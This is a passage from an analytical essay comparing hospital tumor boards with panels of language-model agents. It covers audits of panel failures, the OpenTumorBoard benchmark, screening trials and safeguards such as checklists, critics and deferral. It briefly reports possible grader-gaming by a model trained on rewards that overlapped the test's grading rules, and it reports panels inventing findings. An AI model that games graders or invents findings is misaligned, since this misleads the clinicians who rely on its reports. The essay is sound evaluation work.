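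The auditor's own ability is another limitation. Its instructions for spotting an overruled minority list the question, the image and the conversation, but no answer key, so it had to work out which side was right, although Gemini-3-Flash alone answered only 66% of the hard specialist problems and 69% of one set of scan questions correctly. Some of the panels it audited were also built from Gemini-3-Flash, so it may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

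Some rates also depend on how well the failure applies to a system's design. HealthcareAgent uses a general doctor and safety reviewers rather than a team of specialists, yet the auditor faulted it for generic comments in 91% of cases. Excluding HealthcareAgent lowers the overall rate of generic comments from 43% to 31%.

### A baby who became ill after weaning

One case from the audit shows how several failures can combine. The question is about a baby who is well at birth but develops vomiting, seizures, jaundice and an enlarged liver and spleen after starting baby food. The task is to name the enzyme the baby lacks.

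MedAgents assigned the small model Qwen-3 the roles of pediatrician, geneticist and neonatologist (a specialist in newborns). All three agents diagnosed galactosemia, an inability to process a sugar from milk, and claimed that baby food had introduced lactose into the diet. But newborns already get lactose from milk, so a baby with galactosemia should have become ill much earlier. The timing fits hereditary fructose intolerance, which causes symptoms when a baby first eats fruit or other foods containing fructose.

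The chair wrote that all three specialists agreed and that neonatology further supported the diagnosis, but it didn't compare the diagnosis with the baby's age when the symptoms began. The panel gave the wrong answer. All three doctors who reviewed the chair's summary classed it as authority bias.

In a hospital, a neonatologist's agreement with a geneticist would add evidence, because the neonatologist has treated newborns the geneticist has never seen. Here, one model produced all three opinions, and they shared the same error about baby food. A plain vote would also have failed, since all three agreed. The choice of model probably mattered more than the chair's behaviour. Qwen-3 alone got 17% of the questions in this set right, compared with 66% for Gemini-3-Flash.

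Additional agents can catch false observations, but these can also spread through a panel in the same way. In another case, a MAC agent correctly recognised part of the skull in a photograph but mistook a white specimen label for a surgical clamp. Later messages built on the idea that the picture showed an operation, and the panel unanimously changed the right answer to a wrong one. *When Teamwork Fails*, a study of panels that predict deaths in intensive care, also found that as the tested systems became more complex, they became disproportionately sensitive to small changes in the input.

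### Is repetition a fault?

The audit found that members repeated earlier views in 98.42% of cases. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a sign of an echo chamber, but much of the figure comes from how they defined and counted repetition.

A case counts as repetitive if even one turn is, and there were about 3.3 audited turns per case. If a panel had three turns and each had an independent 50% chance of being repetitive, 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³) would count. The rate per turn is more informative. It was 86.89%, and is still high, at roughly 75%, after a correction for the auditor's errors on the 40 steps that doctors checked.

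The auditor's instructions also define repetition strictly. A turn is repetitive if a member agrees without citing specific evidence or restates an argument in other words. If a reviewer checks a correct answer, finds nothing wrong and writes only "I agree", that turn would count as repetitive. The members also have little new to add, because they run on the same model and have the same file.

Repetition would be a good sign of a bad decision only if it were rarer when the panel is right, and here it can't have been much rarer. Only 155 of the 9,815 audited cases had no repetition, while the four designs that supplied nearly all of the audited cases answered about 73% of their questions correctly. Almost every correct answer must therefore have come with some repetition. Looking for signs of groupthink only in failed committees has the same problem.

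Less repetition didn't bring better answers. With GPT-5.2, HealthcareAgent's reviewers repeated earlier views in 41% of their turns, compared with 96% in ColaCare, probably because each HealthcareAgent reviewer had a separate job, such as checking for emergencies. HealthcareAgent got 440 of 600 questions right, and ColaCare got 455. The two designs differ in too many ways to show how repetition affects accuracy, but the result is a reason not to use repetition as a measure of quality.

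Still, some of the repetition did harm. One question was whether an ultrasound scan beforehand makes it easier to insert a tube into a large neck vein. In the study that the panel had to interpret, ultrasound helped only the 52 patients whose vein did not visibly widen as they breathed, and made no difference for the other 188. The right answer was "maybe", according to the answer key, but all three members answered yes because of the results for the 52. The reviewer repeated their argument and added some general remarks about good practice.

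A review was much more useful in another case, about whether it is harder to insert a breathing tube in a helicopter. One member had answered no because the difference in success rates was not statistically significant. On review, it changed to the correct answer, noting that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the gullet by mistake. Neither review had new facts about the patients, but only the helicopter review tested whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

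Nobody has a comparable figure for doctors. A surgeon on a tumor board who says "I agree with that" would also fail the auditor's test. Running the same auditor on recordings of real boards would show whether panels of models repeat themselves more than doctors do or the standard is unrealistic.

### Job titles and majorities

Zhu and colleagues found authority bias in 28.76% of cases, and the bias seemed to get worse as discussions continued. When a chair combined the members' opinions, the rate was 35.30% in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third.

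These percentages come from the 4,802 summaries the auditor checked in the first round, 310 in the second and 96 in the third. The numbers fall because most panels stopped once they agreed, so the later rounds contain the cases that caused the most disagreement. Suppose that, in every round, chairs defer to job titles in 70% of disputed cases and 33% of the rest. If 310 of the 4,802 cases are disputed and only those continue, the rate will rise from about 35% in the first round to 70% in the second, even though no chair has changed its behaviour. To show that discussion increases authority bias, the researchers would have to compare the same cases across rounds.

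Authority bias also varied widely by model and question type. When GPT-5.2 acted as chair in the first round, the rate was 2.3% for text questions and 37.2% for image questions. With GLM-4.6V as chair, it was 81.0% for image questions. The models may be worse at reading images, which would give a chair more reason to rely on others. The definition also raises the rate for images, because a chair counts as biased if it accepts a description of an image without showing that it looked for itself. A chair that looked but wrote a short summary could therefore be counted as biased.

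The doctors had trouble with this category as well. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They confirmed 13 of the 20 flagged steps, and if the same share held for all flagged cases, the true rate would be closer to 19% than 29%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 20 steps and some cases had several flagged steps.

Two cases show how chairs settle disagreements between members. In the first, members disagreed about whether a patient's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. The agent labelled as a radiologist correctly said yes, and the cardiologist and internist said no. The chair noted that imaging expertise was relevant but chose no because two of the three had said so. In the second, about a CT scan of the pelvis, two specialists held to one answer, but the chair adopted the radiologist's. Both chairs needed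 to look at the scan again, but they decided by majority in the first case and by job title in the second.

The panels overruled a correct minority in 5.11% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show that they handled dissent badly, because any majority rule will sometimes overrule a member who is right. The audit counts those cases but not the ones where the majority correctly overruled a mistaken member. It would be more useful to know how often a minority was right, and how often the panel then adopted its answer.

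### Models in place of a real board

Unlike medical exams, treatment plans usually have no answer key, so OpenTumorBoard compares models with recordings of real tumor boards. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 184 of its 611 cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 shared the best score, 2.78 out of 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 2.53.

A score of 3 means a model kept the board's main direction but changed or left out a substantial part of the plan. A score of 2 means the patient's course of treatment would have been meaningfully different. So on average, even the best models' plans differed from the board's in ways that would matter to a patient.

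One model writes every part in the simulated meeting, so this is not a test of a panel in the usual sense. Because the same model writes both the surgeon's objection and the oncologist's reply, it may well produce a conversation that leads to the conclusion it would have given anyway. Li and colleagues also don't compare the meeting with a plain request for a treatment plan, so the scores can't show whether writing out a discussion helps.

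Li and colleagues report that models with longer outputs tended to agree more with the board (a rank correlation of 0.63), and they take this as support for sustained discussion. But stronger models may just write more. Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for the top score with about 2,800 tokens per case, while Qwen3.8-Max used about 11,300 and scored 2.57.

The scores are also uncertain because another model, Qwen3.8-27B, assigns them, and the researchers have not yet checked its grades against clinicians' judgments. Three doctors reviewed a sample of 15 cases, but only to check whether the case summaries and the boards' conclusions had been extracted faithfully. The grade also depends only on the final conclusion, so a model can score well after a poor discussion.

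More fundamentally, the reference answer is one board's decision. The grading instructions count any decision the board didn't make, or any uncertainty it didn't have, as an alteration. If a board overlooked a heart condition and a model recommended a heart scan before surgery, the model could lose points for being more careful. The researchers had to remove later events, such as the response to treatment, from the case files to stop models from copying the answer, but the score doesn't include the patient's outcome.

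A perfect score of 5 may not be realistic either. Real boards disagree with one another, as the Danish lung cancer boards did, so a second board would probably score below 5 too. Without a score for human boards, we can't tell whether 2.78 is far below what another team of specialists would achieve.

In a separate test, nine models each took a specialist's role and answered specific questions that had come up in the meetings. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3.43 for agreement with the specialist's real answer. The grader found a critical error in 5.6% of its answers and an unsupported claim in 11.8%. Unsupported claims were more common when the question concerned published evidence (23.5%) or clinical trials (31.5%). Giving a model a specialist's role evidently doesn't give it reliable knowledge of the trials that specialist would know.

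Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the recorded discussions. Its score rose from 1.58 to 1.67, but most of that gain probably came from formatting. Before training, 22 of its 184 outputs had no usable conclusion and automatically scored 1. After training, only 3 did. Without those outputs, the average rose only from about 1.66 to 1.68. Further training with rewards raised the overall score to 1.86, a gain that wasn't due to formatting. However, the reward was based partly on the same grading rules as the final test, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. Even a model that matched the boards perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

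### Facts that only one model has

None of this work tests the failure that makes hidden profiles so difficult for people, in which one member has a vital fact and never mentions it. In the audit, all panel members worked from the same case. OpenTumorBoard also leaves out much of the problem, because one model has the whole file and the researchers kept only questions that a board could in principle answer from it.

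The few relevant experiments suggest that models would have trouble too. Debate did worse than random guessing in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's small test with divided evidence. Hao and colleagues' work on conformity suggests one reason. GPT-4o usually failed to adopt the right answer when only one of four others gave it. In a hidden profile, the member with the decisive fact may well be the only one who gives the right answer.

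But models sometimes use information that only one of them has read. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, giving one model a true passage helped the whole panel on common-sense questions. A passage that states the answer is probably easier to pass on than a hidden-profile clue, which may mean little until someone combines it with two others.

A realistic medical test would divide a patient's file among agents as a hospital divides it among staff, giving one the scans, another the pathology report, and a third the notes of a conversation with the patient. Researchers could then record whether any agent mentioned each important fact, whether any agent used it, and whether the panel did better than one model with the complete file. The comparison with one model matters most. A hospital divides information among people because no doctor can master all of it, but a developer can often give everything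 to one model.

### Where the likeness is only verbal

Researchers describe both kinds of failure with the same words, such as "authority bias" and "consensus". The words fit what happens in the conversation, but they can suggest the wrong cause:

| What happens | Common cause in a medical team | Likely cause in a panel |
|---|---|---|
| A member defers to a specialist | Rank, or the specialist's greater knowledge | A job title in the prompt |
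| Members agree too easily | Fear of conflict, loyalty or time pressure | Shared training and the influence of earlier answers |
| The discussion adds little | Some members stay silent | Every agent has to write something at every turn |
| Later work looks worse | Fatigue, less time and fewer people present | Harder cases remain, and the transcript grows |
| A vital fact goes unused | Only one member has it and doesn't mention it | The model overlooks it, or the developer left it out of the file |

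Tumor boards and panels of models differ most in how often their members stay silent. Nurses on tumor boards often say little, and some of what they leave out may matter, so the board can lack information it needs. An agent in a panel speaks whenever the program calls on it. If it has nothing to add, it will usually produce another paragraph of agreement instead of keeping quiet as a doctor could. The auditor counts this as repetition, and the discussion can grow longer without adding information.

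Deference also differs between medical teams and panels of models. A junior doctor may defer to a surgeon to protect a career, but may also be right that the surgeon knows more. An agent has no career to protect, and when all the roles run on one model, the "surgeon" has no extra knowledge. Deferring to a job title is therefore harder to justify in such a panel than in a hospital. It is reasonable only if the title reflects a real difference, such as a stronger model or access to the original scans.

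Fatigue in medical teams has no real counterpart in panels of models. A program can start the fortieth case with an empty transcript, so the model is in the same state as it was for the first. Long transcripts can cause problems within a single case, for example when the software drops the earliest messages, but rest would not fix them.

Panels of models most resemble medical teams in how members are influenced by each other's answers. Doctors and models both sometimes abandon a correct opinion when most of the group disagrees, and both can be misled by a confident argument. The causes are easier to separate in models, because a researcher can rerun a case on models that have no memory of the first attempt, which a hospital can't do with the same doctors and patient. For example, the researcher can swap only the labels "radiologist" and "internist" between runs. If the chair's answer follows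 the label, the job title is responsible. Otherwise, the chair was responding to something else, such as the argument or the number of members who agreed.

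## Which clinical safeguards are worth copying?

Of the safeguards that hospitals use or recommend, recording separate opinions before any discussion has the strongest evidence, from both doctors and models. Choosing which cases to discuss can also work if someone has tested the selection method and keeps checking it. The evidence for checklists, assigned critics and rules about missing facts is much weaker, though some take so little effort that they are worth copying anyway.

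### Choosing which cases to discuss

Case selection keeps routine cases from using up the time that difficult ones need. Under NHS England's optional guidance, every patient stays on the tumor board's list, but those whose needs fit an agreed standard treatment can skip the discussion. First, a consultant or specialist nurse from the team must assess the case, designated specialists must report on the scans and tissue, and all relevant tests must be complete. Patients go to full discussion if they want something other than the standard treatment or if anyone has a doubt about their case, even after the meeting. Every quarter, the team reviews a sample of both groups to check whether any patient belonged in the other group and whether that would have changed the treatment.

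NHS England's guidance gives results about time but doesn't report how the patients who skipped discussion fared. At Barts Health in London, five staff members met for about an hour two days before the meeting to sort the breast cancer cases, and the average list fell from 89 patients to 57. Part of that drop came from postponing patients with incomplete files, whose cases weren't necessarily simple. In the colorectal study mentioned earlier, discussion changed only 3.4% of routine plans. At that rate, a board that skips 32 routine patients a week would miss about one change of plan a week, which might not have been an improvement.

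Few teams seem to follow the guidance closely. In the Royal College of Radiologists survey, 46% of respondents knew about it, and only 13% of those said their meetings had adopted it fully. Yet respondents suggested better case selection more often than any other improvement.

Breast screening in Sweden provides much stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

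| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared afterwards, before the next screening or within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI method would miss more cancers. The rate of cancers that appeared afterwards was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so the method passed, but the trial doesn't show that it missed fewer cancers. An early analysis found that the method cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

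The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and much less from the 11 fewer that appeared later. With random assignment, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so some of the additional ones would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. But the improvement was in invasive cancers, which makes harmless findings a less likely explanation for most of it.

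This trial supports case selection under fairly strict conditions. The system had been trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and follow-up revealed the missed cancers. The radiologist matters because risk scores can be badly wrong. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 1,254 breast cancers, an AI system gave 26 of them the lowest of its ten risk scores. Radiologists had caught three of those 26 at screening. The Swedish trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from selecting cases and how much from marking suspicious areas.

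A panel of models usually has no tested risk score, so developers look at whether the first few answers agree. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tried this on 300 questions that require combining several facts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered each question three times before a debate between two copies:

| First three answers | Questions | Vote was right | Debate corrected a wrong vote | Debate spoiled a right vote |
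|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 |

Debate looks safest when all three answers differ, largely because there are few correct answers for it to spoil. The vote was right on only about 12 of the 74 questions where this happened, and debate spoiled two of those 12. When all three answers agreed, debate spoiled 18 of 66.

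Llama scored 45.0% when it held a debate only if all three answers differed, compared with 43.7% when it debated every question and 40.3% when it never debated. With the same rule, Ministral 3 8B, the study's other model, gained 1.7 points over its best single method. Both gains could be due to chance. Choosing correctly between vote and debate on every question would have brought Llama to 56%, but the rule misses most of the useful debates, because in 31 of the 47 at least two of the first answers matched. The researchers estimate that the rule costs about half as much as debating every question.

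The quarterly audit may be the most useful part of the British rules for developers. If a panel skips discussion when its members agree, the mistakes they share will go undetected unless somebody properly checks a random sample of the skipped questions. If 2% of the skipped answers are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.98^150).

### Written opinions before any exchange

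Separate written opinions prevent members from copying or deferring to one another before they have thought about the case. They also leave a record of who changed their mind.

Screening programmes come closest to routinely collecting independent opinions before discussion. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 Danish mammograms, in which the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers and two readers with arbitration caught 73.9%, with no loss of specificity. This shows the value of a second reader and a procedure for disagreements, but not that the second reader has to work without seeing the first one's opinion,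 because the study had no group that read the mammograms together.

The Norwegian study gives a reason to think that independent readings help. Radiologists caught 69 cancers that the AI system had not given its top score, and in 21 of these cases only one of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram. If they had looked at the images together, the one who saw nothing wrong might have talked the other out of flagging them.

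The case for saving first answers is stronger for models, since a vote among those answers has usually matched or beaten debate on the same budget. Saving them also protects against a discussion that goes wrong. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, had three copies of Qwen2.5-72B debate 500 medical exam questions for one round. The share of questions on which no two copies agreed rose from 0.4% before the debate to 15.2% after it. This is odd, because accuracy hardly changed and debate usually increases agreement. Some copies may have failed to state an answer that the program could read. Either way, a developer who had saved the first answers could still have taken a vote.

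Recording separate opinions before the discussion takes much more work for hospitals than for developers. If 15 board members each spent one minute writing an opinion on each of 30 patients, each meeting would require a total of 7.5 hours of staff time. A debate among models already starts with separate answers, so the program only has to save them.

A developer can also give the saved answers to a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't answered the question yet. This reduces the risk that members stick to their earlier answers.

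### A checklist of required facts

A checklist guards against leaving out something important, such as the earlier radiation dose in the prostate cancer case. British researchers developed one for tumor boards called MDT-QuIC, which a team can use to prepare the file, guide the discussion or record the result. The 175 board members surveyed generally viewed it favourably, and nurses were more hopeful than others that it would help them contribute. Boards that used it together with other changes had better and more efficient discussions, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the checklist. We also don't know whether patients did better.

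In theory, a checklist should help somewhat. In the hidden profile about the 79-year-old man, all three facts against surgery came up in only one discussion out of eight. If a checklist prompted the chair to ask about earlier operations, breathing and the patient's wishes, and this raised each fact's chance of coming up from 50% to 90%, all three would come up in 73% of discussions. But the checklist would help only with facts its writer thought to include.

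For models, the best time for a checklist is before the discussion, when somebody can still get the missing facts. Asking a model to fill in the list is risky because it may invent an entry for an empty field. The audit of medical panels flagged invented findings in about one case in six. It would be safer to allow "not recorded" as an entry and have an ordinary program check that every other entry links to a document. This is a sensible precaution, but it is based on analogy and the audit rather than a test of checklists for panels.

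A long checklist can hold up too many cases. NHS England's minimum data set has ten items. If each were available for 95% of patients, independently of the others, 40% of patients would lack at least one. The guidance reduces this problem by requiring some facts only if they are known or relevant.

### Claims tied to evidence

Members can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In an example from Wang and Yang, three agents recommend atropine, a standard drug for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but give different explanations of how it works. The first is that it stimulates the heart directly, the second that it blocks the nerve signals that slow the heart, and the third that it stops the breakdown of a chemical messenger. The second explanation is correct. The mistake would matter for a patient with a transplanted heart, because surgeons cut those nerves during the operation and atropine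 then usually has no effect. The first explanation wrongly implies that it would work.

To measure how well the reasons match, Wang and Yang split each agent's reasoning into steps. They represent the meaning of each step as a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. If a separate model judges that two steps contradict each other, their similarity counts as −1. The score for agents A and B is

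½ × (average best match for A's steps + average best match for B's steps)

Suppose A has two steps, and their similarities to B's only step are 0.9 and 0.5. A's average is 0.7, B's best match is 0.9, and the score is 0.8.

Wang and Yang compared ordinary debate with a structured format. In this format, each agent states a claim and a ground for it, meaning a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. During the debate it must also take a stance on another agent's claim (agree, disagree or extend), and a disagreement needs a ground of its own. The table shows the average similarity of the agents' steps and the share of steps that the measure counted as contradictions, before and after debate:

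| Debate format and question set | Similarity | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MedQA | 0.801 → 0.787 | 10.4% → 3.5% |
| Ordinary, MedThink-Bench | 0.801 → 0.769 | 14.4% → 5.4% |
| Structured, MedQA | 0.835 → 0.912 | 11.7% → 9.8% |
| Structured, MedThink-Bench | 0.836 → 0.914 | 13.7% → 12.7% |

In the ordinary debates, contradictions became rarer even though the agents' reasons became slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. The drop in contradictions is the less certain of the two results, because it leaves out the questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate. In the worst case, where each of those questions counts as a complete contradiction, ordinary debate would have more contradictions than separate answers. The measure also misses some conflicts, because a step counts as a contradiction only if it conflicts with every step in the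 other agent's reasoning.

The structured format made the reasons much more similar, but I'm not sure a panel should aim for that. Agents that copy each other's claims will also score higher on similarity. If one doctor reaches a diagnosis from a scan and another from a blood test, their agreement is stronger evidence than if both had cited the scan. Yet Wang and Yang classify different but compatible reasons as a severe failure.

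Structured debate did not improve accuracy. Qwen scored 2.4 points lower with it on both sets of questions, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 6 points lower on a set of 100, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Its advantage is that it exposes conflicts. Among the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning, researchers found agents relying on contradictory facts in 2 cases after ordinary debate and 12 after structured debate on MedQA, and in 1 and 15 cases on MedThink-Bench. Structured debate produces about 9% more text and gives someone checking the answer specific claims to look up, though a model can still base its answer on a false claim.

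*TumorBoard*, the system for brain cancer, goes further and requires a link to the patient's file or a guideline. A shared ledger records each claim with its evidence, the period for which it holds, the facts it depends on and any claims it conflicts with. A claim can't support itself through a chain of other claims. A recommendation gets the lowest confidence among the claims it needs, which is better than ignoring the weak ones but can still be too high. If it needs three independent claims with confidences of 90%, 95% and 60%, it gets 60%, although the chance that all three are true is 51%.

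The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on 360 cases. They scored recommended actions with F1, which combines the share of the system's recommendations that are in the reference answer with the share of actions in the reference answer that the system recommends. A perfect score is 1.

| Version | Action F1 | Harmful recommendations | Agreement without evidence |
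|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.772 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| No ledger | 0.733 | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| No critic | 0.749 | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| No safety governor | 0.776 | 11.7% | 4.4% |

This is the right kind of experiment, but these numbers deserve little weight. The paper doesn't name the model behind the agents or give the number or identities of the experts who judged the cases, and it only promises to release its data. It also reports results for a "typed council", which it describes as the system with only the safety governor removed. Those results should match the last row of the table, but they differ, with a score of 0.741 and harmful recommendations in 6.8% of cases. Until somebody explains the difference and repeats the test, the table can at most suggest what each part might do.

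### An assigned critic

A critic is assigned to look for flaws, so that dissent doesn't depend on someone being brave enough to voice it. Janis recommended giving a group member this role to protect against groupthink. On a tumor board, criticism usually comes from members who know something the others don't, like the radiation oncologist who remembered the earlier dose. An assigned critic may have no such knowledge, so the success of criticism on tumor boards is only weak evidence that assigning a critic helps.

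An early test with models, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024), used GPT-4 Turbo on 16 cases in which biased thinking had led real doctors to the wrong diagnosis. Three teams of agents each worked through every case five times. In the first team, one agent gave an initial diagnosis, a second played devil's advocate and a third took notes. This team's final top two diagnoses included the right one in 64% of runs. Adding a specialist raised this to 69%, and replacing the specialist with a senior doctor who discussed biases raised it to 76%.

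All three teams had a devil's advocate, so the study can't show what the role contributed. The researchers had also told the first agent to make swift assumptions, and its initial diagnosis was wrong in every run, so almost any review would have helped. The differences between teams are uncertain too, since the 80 runs for each team repeat the same 16 cases.

A small experiment in *Statistical Scouting* shows that telling a model to criticise its answers can backfire. The researchers took the 127 questions on which Llama's three answers agreed, asked it for exactly one reason why the answer might be wrong, and then had it choose whether to change or keep the answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The wording may have caused this, because the prompt demanded a reason for doubt and none for confidence. But an objection that the model always raises doesn't help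 identify which answers are wrong. Since 48% of these answers were wrong, an answer the model objects to still has a 48% chance of being wrong.

A critic is useful only if it sometimes finds nothing wrong. *TumorBoard* handles this better by having the critic work through a fixed list of problems, such as an outdated source, a missing prerequisite or an overlooked reason not to give a drug. The critic must name the claim it disputes, and the specialist must then supply new evidence, narrow the claim, lower its confidence or pass the question to a person. The critic generates about a fifth of the system's text. A developer deciding whether the extra text is worthwhile should first measure how often the critic objects to answers known to be right.

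### A chair who cannot erase dissent

A single recorded recommendation can make a divided group look united, as it did on the lung cancer team that Kee and colleagues studied. NHS England requires a record of the board's recommendation but not of any objections. The treating clinician can still depart from the recommendation, which Gore (2017) calls guidance in *Transforming MDTM*.

Some screening studies have a stronger rule, under which a single objection forces another review but doesn't decide the case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which an AI system read each mammogram in addition to two radiologists, who couldn't see its result. A high enough AI risk score sent the mammogram to the consensus conference, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. In the study, this worked better than conventional reading.

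The same rule would have forced another look at the scan when the audited panel's chair overruled the radiologist agent about enlarged ventricles. I know of no controlled test of this rule for panels of models. *TumorBoard* does restrict its chair, who must preserve disagreements and can't release a recommendation that the safety governor has blocked. But the researchers never tested a version without these restrictions, so their results, even if we trust them, don't show what the restrictions add.

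Recording dissent takes almost no effort, but acting on every objection can take a lot, especially with a large panel. If each reviewer independently objected to 5% of correct answers, a panel of three would send 14% of correct answers to an unnecessary second review (1 − 0.95³), and a panel of nine would send 37%. A developer could limit this by requiring the objector to name a specific fact that someone can check. The developer would still have to decide how to present the remaining dissent to the person who makes the final decision.

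### Deferral when evidence is missing

A tumor board can postpone a case when a pathology report is missing. A panel of language models needs an explicit rule for deferral, because a model will usually answer even when the case file doesn't support an answer.

The simplest rule is to defer to a person when the members all give different answers, and the results in *Statistical Scouting* allow a rough estimate of its effect. Llama's vote was right on 40% of all 300 questions. If the 74 questions with three different answers had gone to a person, the vote would have been right on 48% of the rest. For Ministral, deferring 31% of the questions would have raised accuracy from 49% on the full set to 62% on the rest. However, people would have many deferred questions to answer, and many of the remaining answers would still be wrong. The rule can also miss errors when models all lack the same fact,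 because they may agree on the same wrong answer.

A rule to defer when evidence is missing could catch some of those cases. In *TumorBoard*, the safety governor applies stricter conditions to riskier statements. A summary needs only a source that supports it. A diagnosis also requires the agents to have resolved any contradictions, and a treatment recommendation needs current guidelines, every prerequisite and a plan for monitoring the patient. When the researchers deleted a decisive fact from the file, the system reportedly deferred 84.2% of cases and made a harmful recommendation in 5.8%.

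The paper also reports that the governor reduced harmful recommendations by 7.8 percentage points but increased needless deferrals by 4.3 points. If both figures refer to the same set of cases, the governor is worth having unless a needless deferral does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a harmful recommendation. A deferral would rarely be that harmful in brain cancer, but it could be in an emergency, where waiting is dangerous. Given the doubts about the experiment, a hospital would have to measure both rates itself before relying on this calculation.

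### One medication question from start to finish

The patient in the earlier question about warfarin and ibuprofen might already have tried paracetamol for the sore knee without success. Three models with similar ability but different weaknesses would make a good panel for this case. If each model answers once and revises once, and a critic and a chair each add one message, the panel uses at least eight model calls, so a developer should compare it with a vote among at least eight separate answers.

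| Step | What happens to the question | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Case selection | The standard advice is no, but it doesn't solve this patient's problem, so the question goes to the panel | Evidence from a randomised trial in screening; weak evidence for models |
| Separate answers | Two models answer no. The third answers yes, at a low dose with a drug that protects the stomach. The program saves all three | Evidence from models; indirect evidence from doctors |
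| Checklist | A program finds no recent kidney test and no entry about past stomach bleeding | Analogy |
| Claims and grounds | One "no" rests on ibuprofen making warfarin stronger. The other rests on ibuprofen irritating the stomach and making platelets, the cells that start a clot, work less well | Evidence that conflicts become easier to see, but not that answers improve |
| Critic | It points out that protecting the stomach doesn't prevent bleeding elsewhere | Mostly analogy |
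| Chair | It answers no and records the third model's answer with its reason | Analogy with screening |
| Deferral | The panel leaves the choice of another painkiller to a pharmacist, who can get the missing facts | Analogy with tumor boards; one poorly documented test with models |

The models' reasons matter here even though two of them agree. A normal result on the patient's regular clotting test would be reassuring only if the sole danger were that ibuprofen strengthens warfarin, because the test doesn't measure stomach damage or how well the platelets work. If the panel recorded only two votes for "no", the pharmacist would get no warning about the test's limits.

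The deferral can also cover only part of the question. The missing kidney test affects which painkiller is suitable, but no result could make ibuprofen a good idea. The patient can learn today that they shouldn't take ibuprofen, and wait only for the choice of alternative.

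## What does the person who decides need from a panel?

The person who decides needs to know where a panel's members disagree and why, and needs few enough warnings to take each one seriously. In several experiments, wrong advice led doctors to give up right answers, so somebody should also record what the person thinks before seeing the panel's verdict. Without that record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the advice helped.

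### Who answers for the decision

The doctor who acts on a tumor board's recommendation is responsible for the result, but others share some of that responsibility. If the plan rests on a misread scan, for example, the radiologist is responsible for the reading. The treating doctor can also phone the radiologist before the operation to ask how certain the finding is.

No model on a panel holds a medical licence, so a doctor who follows the panel's advice also takes responsibility for work that human colleagues would otherwise answer for. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients by text chat. One agent takes the history, a second removes any personal medical advice from the messages, and a third drafts notes, a diagnosis and a plan. The patient gets no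 diagnosis until a doctor has reviewed the draft, and that doctor is accountable for it.

This works only if the doctor can check the draft. A family doctor can probably tell whether a plan for a chest infection makes sense, but an oncologist who approves a panel's reading of a biopsy may not be able to read the biopsy themselves. Doctors have the most to gain from a panel on questions they know little about, where they are also least able to catch its mistakes.

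### How advice changes doctors' answers

Advice can strongly influence specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made the suggestions up, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised the first figure in each pair.

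*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI answers helped and misled the same physicians. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, a model that searches medical literature, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

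The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of these 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done better by always following it. If they had followed it only when it was right, they would have reached 94%. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* didn't outperform their AI either.

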